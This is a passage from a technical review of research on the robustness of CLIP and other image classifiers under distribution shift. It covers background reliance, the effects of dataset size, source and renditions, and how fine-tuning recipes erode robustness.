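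The larger network is more accurate on hard photographs of both flamingos and jaguars, but the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs shrinks only for flamingos. On hard photographs of flamingos, taken against the sky, accuracy rises from 28% to 82%, and the drop shrinks from 38 points to 9. For jaguars, accuracy rises from 6% to 68% on hard photographs and from 17% to 83% on easy ones, so the drop grows slightly, from 11 points to 15.

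The selection procedure could also have exaggerated the size effect. Wang and colleagues chose photographs that were hard for a ViT-B/32, and a ViT-B/16 is more likely than a ViT-L/14 to share its weaknesses. That ViT-B/32 was trained on LAION-400M, so the selection may also have put other LAION-400M models at a disadvantage and made LAION-2B look better than it is. The photographs are also especially hard with the sentence used to choose them, since the selecting model's drop falls from 30.2 to 23.5 points when 80 phrasings replace that sentence. Repeating the selection with a large CLIP model would show how much the comparison depends on the choice of selecting model.

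### How much of the drop comes from backgrounds

Later studies question whether CounterAnimal mainly measures reliance on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) used a segmentation model to cut out the animal, placed it on plain grey and cropped the picture around it. If backgrounds caused the whole drop, removing them should eliminate it, but more than half remained for a CLIP ViT-L/14, whose drop fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

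Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label to choose which cut-out object to classify, which isn't possible in practice. Choosing without the label made little difference, leaving a drop of 8.8 points. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline of the object as an extra input, and its drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input.

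Even the 6.5-point reduction for the ordinary CLIP model may overstate the effect of backgrounds. Cropping also enlarges the animal and removes other objects, and either change could help more on the hard photographs.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to identify the cause of each error. Their method groups the patches of an image into clusters with similar embeddings, then blocks the network's attention to one cluster at a time. They measure a cluster's contribution to the prediction by how much blocking it weakens the match between the image and the predicted class name. They count an error as background-driven if the important clusters lie mostly outside the object.

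They applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. That is about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so backgrounds account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Across both groups, about 60% of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

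This method probably understates the influence of backgrounds because it examines only errors. Suppose a network recognises a polar bear partly from the snow. On grass, it loses that cue and may mistake the polar bear for another species of bear while using only the animal's features. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the missing snow caused it. Removing the background from both groups, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, removes this cue as well, so their estimate is more useful here. Hard photographs may also differ from easy ones in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the flamingos in the two groups have different poses, which could explain part of the larger network's gain on them.

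### Other evidence on larger CLIP models

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to vary backgrounds more systematically. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 backgrounds. Other versions change the object's size, viewpoint and position. The table shows how three networks trained on LAION-2B performed on the images with new backgrounds and on those with rescaled objects.

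| Network | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Errors driven by background | Accuracy, rescaled objects | Errors driven by background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |

On the new backgrounds, larger networks are slightly more accurate, but backgrounds cause about the same share of their errors. On the rescaled objects, the corresponding share falls slightly as the networks get larger. The same three networks differ much more on CounterAnimal, where their accuracies on the hard images are 66.3%, 73.1% and 77.0%. This contrast suggests that much of the gain on CounterAnimal comes from better recognition of animals. However, COVAR's images are synthetic, and mistakes by the editing model could affect all the networks.

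The COVAR results on patch size are also mixed. For models pretrained on DataComp-1B, backgrounds cause 23.6% of ViT-B/32's errors on the new backgrounds and 14.2% of ViT-B/16's, which supports the view of Agarwal and colleagues that smaller patches reduce reliance on backgrounds. But with OpenAI's data, the share is slightly higher for ViT-B/16 (15.6%) than for ViT-B/32 (14.0%).

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models ranging from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. They broke each image's embedding into a small number of recognisable components and estimated how much each one contributed to a prediction. They report that even the larger models rely on components unrelated to the intended meaning of a class, including ones tied to spurious features or to words with several meanings. Increasing model size therefore doesn't remove the problem, though it could still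 reduce it. They also found that CLIP was more robust to a dataset's spurious features when it classified by class names than when it used linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings. Zero-shot results on CounterAnimal may therefore not carry over to a linear probe on the same network.

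## Separating the amount of data from its source

A larger pretraining set usually differs from a smaller one in more than its number of images. It may come from other websites, cover more classes and styles, and contain pictures that closely resemble the test images. *CLIMP* (2026) presents image-text models that use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and learn from the 12 million pairs of CC-12M. On ImageNet-O, they beat a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, which has 167 times as many pairs. The paper presents this as direct evidence that architecture can outweigh the scale of the data, but the models differ in architecture, dataset size and image source at once. In addition, ImageNet-O shows objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it tests how a model handles unfamiliar classes rather than domain shift.

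Researchers have varied the number of images by taking random subsets of one source, and varied the kind of images by comparing equal-sized sets from different sources. The conclusions from these two types of experiment seem at first to conflict.

### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

Fang and colleagues considered five reasons why CLIP might have higher effective robustness than ImageNet models: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the written class descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to give matching images and captions similar representations.

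To isolate the effect of captions, Fang et al. (2022) needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, and they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them to create ImageNet-Captions. In 94% of cases, this text contains the name of the image's class. They trained one ResNet-50 on this dataset with CLIP's method and another as an ordinary classifier. Both models followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted images, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP-style model with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

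They then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a web dataset on which CLIP does become robust. They trained a ViT-B/16 on its 14.8 million images alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. Next they fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the image-caption pairs. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, so training on the images could produce the robustness with very little language.

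The remaining candidates also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. In over a hundred trials with different class descriptions, some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and blending CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet's images had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the training images was the dominant cause.

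Fang and colleagues' case against dataset size is weaker than the rest of their argument. YFCC-15M has 32 times as many images as ImageNet-Captions, so the two datasets differ in both size and source. They ruled out size by citing the random-subsampling results of Taori, Miller and their colleagues, but those subsets were far smaller than CLIP's training set. Their conclusion also applies only to robustness measured against an ImageNet baseline. When Shi and colleagues added a YFCC test set to the baseline, most of the YFCC models' advantage disappeared.

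### Six web sources and their mixtures

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six web sources of more similar size by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each.

| Source | Pairs | Origin | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr | none |
| LAION | 15 million | random sample of LAION's web pairs | ImageNet-R |
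| Shutterstock | 15 million | stock photographs | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | 12 million | web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 million | Reddit | ObjectNet |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia | none |

On ImageNet-V2, all six sources produced the same line. On the other tests their lines differed, and no source was best on every test. Three of the sources have 15 million pairs each, so size can't explain the differences among those three.

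Nguyen and colleagues then mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. The mixture gave a line between those of the two separate sources, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave practically the same line as the 15-million-pair mixture. This comparison tests dataset size directly at a scale well beyond ImageNet's, although it covers only one doubling.

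Averaging the predictions of two models, each trained on one source, also gives the same line as training a single model on a mixture of the two sources. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source would change effective robustness without training on the combined set.

A simple theory explains why the proportions matter and the total doesn't. Suppose there are two classes, and the images of a training source differ between the classes along a direction θ. A linear classifier trained on *n* images in *d* dimensions learns this direction with a random error that shrinks as *n* grows. Let θ<sub>in</sub> and θ<sub>out</sub> be the corresponding directions in the two test sets, and let ρ<sub>in</sub> and ρ<sub>out</sub> be the strength of the class signal relative to the noise in each. Nguyen and colleagues show that, when *n* and *d* are large,

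Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>out</sub>) / Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>in</sub>) = ρ<sub>out</sub> · cos(θ<sub>out</sub>, θ) / (ρ<sub>in</sub> · cos(θ<sub>in</sub>, θ)),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the probit transform. Each probit is proportional to √(*n*/*d*), so *n* cancels when one is divided by the other.

Suppose the ratio is two thirds and the classifier scores 72.6% in-distribution and 65.5% out-of-distribution, which correspond to probits of 0.6 and 0.4. Four times as many images from the same source would double both probits, raising the accuracies to 88.5% and 78.8% but keeping the classifier on its line. If the developer adds a second source instead, the learned direction becomes an average of the two sources' directions, weighted by their numbers of images, and the ratio falls between those of the separate sources.

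The theory assumes that a larger sample only makes the estimate of a fixed direction more precise. But a deep network might learn features from 100 million images that it can't learn from 1 million, in which case dataset size could also change the line.

### When more pretraining images raise effective robustness

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, concluded that the amount of pretraining data was the main influence on effective robustness. They pretrained convolutional networks on random subsets of ImageNet or of iNaturalist's labelled photographs of plants and animals. They fine-tuned each network on the 129,809 training images of iWildCam-WILDS and compared its macro F1 score on images from the same cameras with its score on images from new cameras.

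Networks pretrained on 5,000 images were about as robust as networks without any pretraining. Pretraining on 25,000 images, only about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, made them clearly more robust, and larger subsets increased robustness further.

The researchers also held the number of images fixed and changed their content or labels.

| Change at a fixed number of pretraining images | Effect on effective robustness |
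|---|---|
| Four times the classes with a quarter of the images each | none, at 60,000 and at 300,000 images |
| Animal classes instead of object classes | none |
| 12 subclasses in each broad class instead of 4 | none |
| 232 broad labels instead of 1,000 | slightly lower |
| 5 broad labels instead of 1,000 | lower, but above no pretraining |
| iNaturalist instead of ImageNet | none |
| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | much lower |

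The result for animals is surprising because iWildCam contains only animals. But source did matter when the pretraining images did not look like photographs. Natural-looking images gave much more robustness than ten times as many fractals. Images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images and slightly less well at 1.2 million. The finding that quantity matters most therefore holds for natural-looking images, but not for every source.

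Training length may account for some of the effect of data quantity. Every pretraining run lasted 90 epochs, so a network pretrained on 5,000 images processed 450,000 samples, while one pretrained on all of ImageNet processed 115 million.

Ramanujan and colleagues chose iWildCam because Miller and colleagues had found the largest benefit from pretraining there. Results on DomainNet, where each class appears in photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles, suggest that such a benefit is unusual. For most pairs of styles, networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from scratch followed the same line. The clearest exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches, where subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 ImageNet images all gave about the same modest improvement, far less than the full set gave.

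In their own web-scale tests, the effect of dataset size disappeared. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION pairs for the same number of steps and tested them zero-shot on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. The line didn't change significantly with dataset size.

### Why the findings differ

These studies varied different things, which the table sets side by side.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Number of images or pairs | Test | Did effective robustness rise with size? |
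|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | the task's own training set | 40,000 to 1.28 million | ImageNet-V2 | no |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | a separate pretraining set | 5,000 to 1.28 million | iWildCam, after fine-tuning | yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | an even mixture of two web sources | 15 and 30 million | ImageNet shifts, zero-shot | no |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | a web pretraining set | 10 to 100 million | ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, zero-shot | no |

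The first two rows probably differ because the subset played a different role in each. The range of sizes can't explain the difference, because the ranges overlap. Taori and colleagues shrank the only set their networks learned from, so the mixture of images stayed the same. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the iWildCam training set fixed and varied the number of pretraining images, which changed the overall mixture. In the theory of Nguyen and colleagues, a change in the mixture moves the line.

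This explanation is an inference, because the theory describes a linear classifier trained on two sets at once, not pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Shrinking the pretraining set and the iWildCam training set by the same factor could test it. If the mixture matters, the line should hardly move.

The effect of pretraining also depends on the shift. At the same in-distribution accuracy, pretraining improves out-of-distribution accuracy on iWildCam but not on FMoW-WILDS, so FMoW-WILDS has no robustness gain that a smaller pretraining set could reduce. Ramanujan and colleagues say they don't know why iWildCam differs.

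The range of sizes may still explain why the effect fades at web scale. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP models, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, lie on the same iWildCam line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. This suggests that the benefit levels off below about a million images. But CLIP also differs from those networks in its images and training method, so comparing models pretrained on different-sized subsets of one web source would give a firmer answer.

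### Images that resemble the test

A larger web sample is also more likely to contain pictures very similar to the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used a CLIP model's embeddings to find the training image most similar to each test image. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 69% of the ImageNet-Sketch images that had a near-copy in its training set, but 35% of those without a similar training image.

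This correlation doesn't prove that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, since common objects are probably both easier to recognise and more often drawn. The researchers therefore removed similar images and retrained the model. They started from a deduplicated, 200-million-image version of LAION-400M and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the closest ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was closer. The remaining set was no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is.

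Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch took out 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and lowered accuracy on that test set from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. On the other four test sets, the effect was under 1%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

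The pruned set still had about 150 times as many images as ImageNet, so this experiment can't show whether size or diversity explains the remaining robustness. The pruning also removed only the sketches closest to a test image. It might remove a sketch of a dog but keep one of a cat, so the model could still learn what sketches look like.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, ambiguous images or renditions (drawings, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures). They then used classifiers trained on these labels to select 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with thresholds set for 98% precision. Using the same classifiers, they also found that more than 6% of the images in the 2023 experiment's training set were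 still renditions after pruning.

The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 models trained on sets of 57 million pairs. The researchers cleaned the test sets with the same classifiers.

| Training set | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
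| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6% | 42.1% |

With the number of image-text pairs fixed, removing renditions from the training data more than halved accuracy on renditions and slightly raised accuracy on natural images. The resulting models had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION samples on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but much less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Much of CLIP's advantage on those two tests therefore comes from training on other pictures in the same styles.

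Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison at five sizes from 4 to 57 million pairs. At every size, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on an equal-sized random sample. It is uncertain whether this ratio holds for billions of pairs, although they see no sign that it would change.

A random web sample contains a roughly constant share of renditions, such as sketches, so their number grows with the sample. A 57-million-pair sample has an estimated 4.5 to 7.9 million of them. When accuracy on sketches rises with dataset size, the cause could be the extra sketches, the extra photographs, or both. The mixing experiments suggest that both contribute. Renditions raised accuracy on renditions far more efficiently than natural images did, but a model trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the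 same accuracy.

The best ratio of renditions to natural images is less clear. The paper's text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 1:1 to 3:1.

### Diversity, concept frequency and filtering

Training on other styles can help even when the tested style is missing from the training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on natural images combined with images in selected styles from DomainNet, keeping the total number of images comparable. They then tested it on sketches of some DomainNet classes, with all DomainNet classes as possible answers.

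| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding images in four other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes then lowered it slightly. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen sketched, which would mislead it when those classes were possible answers on the test. Accuracy rose when the added sketches showed classes that weren't possible answers. More images of the right style can therefore lower accuracy if they cover the wrong classes.

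Training on more diverse styles didn't always help. Models still failed on Quickdraw, a collection of very simple drawings, and adding some styles slightly lowered accuracy on the style being tested. Kempf and colleagues also found that diversity made ordinary classifiers more robust, as Fang and colleagues would predict, but that CLIP remained more robust than they were. Language supervision may therefore contribute more to robustness than the ImageNet-Captions experiment suggests.

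Kempf and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Ramanujan and colleagues, who found no benefit from diversity. But Ramanujan and colleagues mostly varied which classes the photographs showed, whereas Kempf and colleagues varied the style of the images. Variety of style is more relevant to a shift in style, such as from photographs to sketches.

The frequency of individual concepts is another possible explanation for gains attributed to total dataset size. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that a model's zero-shot accuracy on a concept rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how often the concept appears in pretraining. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 10 more. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for similarity between the training and test sets. Enlarging a random sample tenfold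 gives every concept about ten times as many examples, so it can't separate the effect of total size from that of concept frequency. A developer who needs better accuracy on a few rare classes could collect images of just those classes, which would cost much less than enlarging the whole dataset.

Filtering makes a dataset smaller but can improve the model trained on it. LAION used an OpenAI CLIP model to discard pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. In the theory of Nguyen and colleagues, filtering improves robustness if the filtering model is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered data, but the resulting model can be at most as robust as the filtering model. They note that nobody had checked whether OpenAI's CLIP meets this condition for LAION's raw data.

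Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training on a 100-million-image subset of LAION gave roughly the same accuracy as training on the 200-million-image set. But they chose the subset for its similarity to six ImageNet test sets, so models trained on it may do worse on other tests. Filtering can also lower accuracy overall. When Fang and colleagues kept only the English captions in ImageNet-Captions, the set shrank by a fifth and ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5%.

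Comparisons of published models give mixed evidence on whether filtering improves robustness. On CounterAnimal, models trained on the filtered DFN-2B set did far better than those trained on the larger LAION-2B. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data such as DataComp-1B reduces reliance on backgrounds, but in their own comparison with OpenAI's data, it did so for ViT-B/16 and not for ViT-B/32. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four ViT-L/14 CLIP models with different training sets. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were all between 6.3% and 9.5%, and the paper concludes that robustness to such shifts depends little on the training data. But all four models probably learned from many renditions, so the comparison can't show how they would perform without them.

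Models for satellite data provide some indirect evidence that pretraining on a narrow source can be worse than not pretraining at all. In *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2025) pretrained the SatCLIP model on data from different parts of the world, then trained classifiers to identify ecological zones from its output. In Africa, the F1 score was 0.78 after pretraining on locations worldwide, 0.59 after pretraining only on forests, and 0.66 without pretraining.

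### Controls for a claim about amount

Nested random subsets of one source show the effect of size for that source only. To learn whether the effect depends on the source, the experimenter can repeat the comparison with a second source, for example using 15 and 60 million pairs from both YFCC and LAION. If each source has its own line relating accuracy under shift to in-distribution accuracy, and more data only moves a model up that line, size has raised accuracy and the source has determined effective robustness. If models trained on the larger sets lie above the lines for the smaller sets, size itself has increased effective robustness.

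Random subsets can't show which of the added images helped. To find out, the experimenter needs to train models on a small grid of datasets, varying the number of photographs while holding the number of renditions fixed, and vice versa. If accuracy on sketches rises only with the number of renditions, the gain should be attributed to renditions rather than to dataset size. The same design works for any feature of the shift that a classifier can label, such as camera angle or background.

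Overlap between the training and test images needs a separate check. The experimenter should remove near-copies and other close matches to the test images from every training subset, retrain, and compare the results with those of models trained after removing the same number of images at random. Without this control, the effect of having fewer images would look like an effect of overlap. Removing test images that have duplicates in the training data takes less compute, but the model keeps whatever it learned from similar pictures.

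If the model is fine-tuned before the test, the experimenter should vary the fine-tuning set as well as the pretraining set. Including a condition without pretraining shows whether pretraining affects robustness to the chosen shift at all.

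## What survives fine-tuning on the target task

Most of the web-scale experiments tested models zero-shot, but developers with labelled images usually fine-tune a model before using it. Fine-tuning can reduce the benefit of extra pretraining images or parameters in two ways. It may overwrite what the network learned in pretraining (*catastrophic forgetting*). It also raises in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so the model needs higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to count as robust.

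Because of the second effect, a model can lose effective robustness while getting better on shifted images. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fitted a baseline for ImageNet-V2 with a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.49 on the logit scale. This baseline predicts 47% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet, and 69% for a model with 80%. Suppose fine-tuning takes a model from 60% to 80% on ImageNet and from 52% to 69% on ImageNet-V2. The model gains 17 points on the shifted images, but its effective robustness falls from 5 points to zero.

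### Effective robustness rises and then falls

Andreassen and colleagues measured accuracy on the original and shifted test sets after every epoch of fine-tuning. Their main comparison used the BiT versions of ResNet-50x1, ResNet-101x3 and ResNet-152x4, pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M. The target task was CIFAR-10, and the shifted test was CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of its test set. Effective robustness generally rose to a peak, then faded as the network approached its final accuracy. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

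The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger pretraining sets. The smallest network pretrained on the smallest set was an exception. Its peak was higher than that of the same network pretrained on more images, and higher than those of larger networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Andreassen and colleagues could not tell whether this exception came from the combination of sizes or from some detail of the pretraining.

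The three pretraining sets are different collections, so Andreassen and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of dataset size on ResNet-101x3 networks that Djolonga and colleagues had pretrained on random fractions of JFT-300M. The peak rose with the number of images up to 32 million, then levelled off. All the networks had trained for the same number of steps, and Andreassen and colleagues suspect that this limited the benefit of the largest fractions. This is plausible, since large datasets also needed longer training in the supervised grids.

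By the end of fine-tuning, a ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT-300M and adapted to ImageNet had lost all its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Andreassen and colleagues don't know why the result differed between these shifts.

Forgetting can't explain the loss on ImageNet-V2, because only a new last layer was trained on the pretrained BiT networks and the encoder did not change. In another experiment, fine-tuning all of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.

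Fine-tuning changes which images the network gets right. Every standard ImageNet model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet validation images. At its peak, the best pretrained network classified 237 of these images correctly, or about 10%. By the end of fine-tuning, its errors overlapped with those of other models about as much as a standard model's errors do.

### When to measure

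A study should use the final model for its main result. The peak in effective robustness helps show what pretraining contributed, but a developer can find it only by testing on labelled shifted images. Stopping at the peak would also mean lower accuracy, because ID and OOD accuracy both keep rising while effective robustness falls. A study that reports the peak should first average several runs, since the maximum of a noisy curve tends to overestimate the true peak.

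The rule for stopping fine-tuning should depend only on held-out in-distribution images and be the same for every combination of dataset and model size. A fixed number of epochs can leave a small network well short of its final accuracy while a large one has converged. The small network might then appear to have more effective robustness only because its fine-tuning is less complete.

A comparison of pretraining sets is also misleading if one model is zero-shot and another is fine-tuned. Andreassen and colleagues tested a network pretrained on JFT-300M on ImageNet without fine-tuning, by matching JFT classes to ImageNet classes. It had about as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as a zero-shot CLIP model, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. A CLIP model with a last layer trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness. Part of zero-shot CLIP's advantage on this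 test therefore seems to come from skipping fine-tuning, so a comparison of pretraining sets should fine-tune all its models in the same way or not at all.

### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

The loss can be much larger when the fine-tuning set is small. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, built a benchmark from eight shifted versions of ImageNet. Six are the ImageNet shifts described at the start of this report, and the other two turn validation images into cartoons and drawings by computer. The researchers fine-tune a model on one of the eight sets and test it on the other seven, then repeat this for each set. The score for fine-tuning on set *i* is

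*R<sub>i</sub>* = (1/7) · Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*A<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) − *A*<sub>0</sub>(*j*)),

where *A*<sub>0</sub>(*j*) is the accuracy on set *j* before this fine-tuning and *A<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) is the accuracy after it. The overall score is the average of the eight results, so a negative score means that fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other sets.

The table gives the average accuracy of five ViT-B/16 networks on the shifted sets after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. The averages are calculated from the published results. "AugReg" marks networks pretrained with the augmentation and regularisation of Steiner and colleagues.

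| Pretraining set | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, AugReg | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | 50.1% | 50.0% | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

The two networks with the most pretraining data start with the highest accuracy and end with the lowest. They also differ from the others in their training objective, so Hwang and colleagues tested CLIP models pretrained on less data. The next table shows zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 models. Its last two columns come from a separate experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 kinds of car, and tested them on ImageNet.

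| Pretraining set | Average change on the shifted sets | ImageNet, before cars | ImageNet, after cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | −7.3 | 52.5% | 43.9% |
| LAION-400M | −23.8 | 59.6% | 14.2% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −27.0 | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| LAION-2B | −33.0 | 66.6% | 6.8% |

(Another table in the paper swaps the starting accuracies of the LAION-400M and OpenAI models, which makes no practical difference.)

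After fine-tuning on cars, the LAION-100M model lost about a sixth of its ImageNet accuracy, the LAION-400M model three quarters and the LAION-2B model nine tenths. Because these losses are fractions of each model's own starting accuracy, differences in starting accuracy aren't enough to explain them. CLIP's training method can't be the whole cause either, since the LAION-100M model also used it. However, these published models may differ in training length and other settings as well as in dataset size.

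The cars experiment measures forgetting rather than robustness to domain shift as defined here, because the classes change between fine-tuning and testing. A developer who only needs to classify cars may not care whether the model still recognises other objects, and a better test for them would use photographs of the same 196 kinds of car in unusual conditions.

The advantage of a larger network survived fine-tuning much better. Three ViTs with 22, 86 and 307 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k with AugReg, averaged 46.5%, 57.8% and 64.6% on the shifted sets before fine-tuning and 44.2%, 52.3% and 62.5% afterwards. The largest stayed about 18 points ahead of the smallest. This comparison holds the pretraining set fixed, but it doesn't include the web-scale sets on which the collapse occurred.

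### The data or the recipe

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned every model for ten epochs using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001. These settings are standard for ImageNet classifiers, but researchers who fine-tune CLIP usually use AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate near 0.00001. Switching to that recipe reduced the average loss of the LAION-2B network in the first table from 38.1 points to 4.8.

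The effect was just as large for zero-shot CLIP models with a ViT-B/16. The final accuracies below are again averages over the shifted sets, calculated from the published changes.

| Pretraining set | Before | Change with SGD | Change with AdamW | Final accuracy with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 50.2% | −32.5 | −2.2 | 48.0% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 48.8% | −31.2 | −0.9 | 47.9% |
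| LAION-2B | 53.5% | −37.4 | −2.6 | 50.9% |

With AdamW, the LAION-2B model still loses slightly more accuracy than the other two, but it ends with the highest accuracy. A developer who used only the SGD results would choose the wrong model. All three models reached 99.6% accuracy on their fine-tuning images, so the milder recipe doesn't avoid the damage by failing to learn.

Hwang and colleagues emphasise that the ordering of the accuracy losses persists among networks previously fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The two CLIP networks still lose the most with AdamW, while the supervised ones stay within three points of their starting accuracy. This supports the claim that models pretrained on web-scale data are more fragile under fine-tuning, but not the stronger claim that they end up less accurate.

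The milder optimizer is only part of the explanation, because at a learning rate of 0.001 it did even worse than SGD. The LAION-2B network lost 56.1 points in that setting and learned only 78.7% of its fine-tuning images. It lost fewer points with SGD at a lower learning rate, but once it had fitted the fine-tuning images, it still lost far more than the 5.5 points that the ImageNet-21k network with AugReg lost.

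Some of the fine-tuning sets contain only 200 of ImageNet's classes, so a model might do worse afterwards because it has stopped predicting the missing ones. To check whether missing classes or unusual image styles caused the collapse, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet's validation images, which are ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes. The LAION-2B network's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch still fell from 55.4% to 23.4%, so neither explanation is sufficient. The ImageNet-1k network with AugReg gained 1.5 points on the same test.

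The number of fine-tuning images matters more. The validation set has only 50 images per class, whereas the full ImageNet-1k training set has nearly 1,300. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on subsets of that training set, smaller subsets reduced accuracy more on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. A model pretrained on web-scale data that keeps its advantage after fine-tuning on a million images may therefore lose it after fine-tuning on a few thousand.

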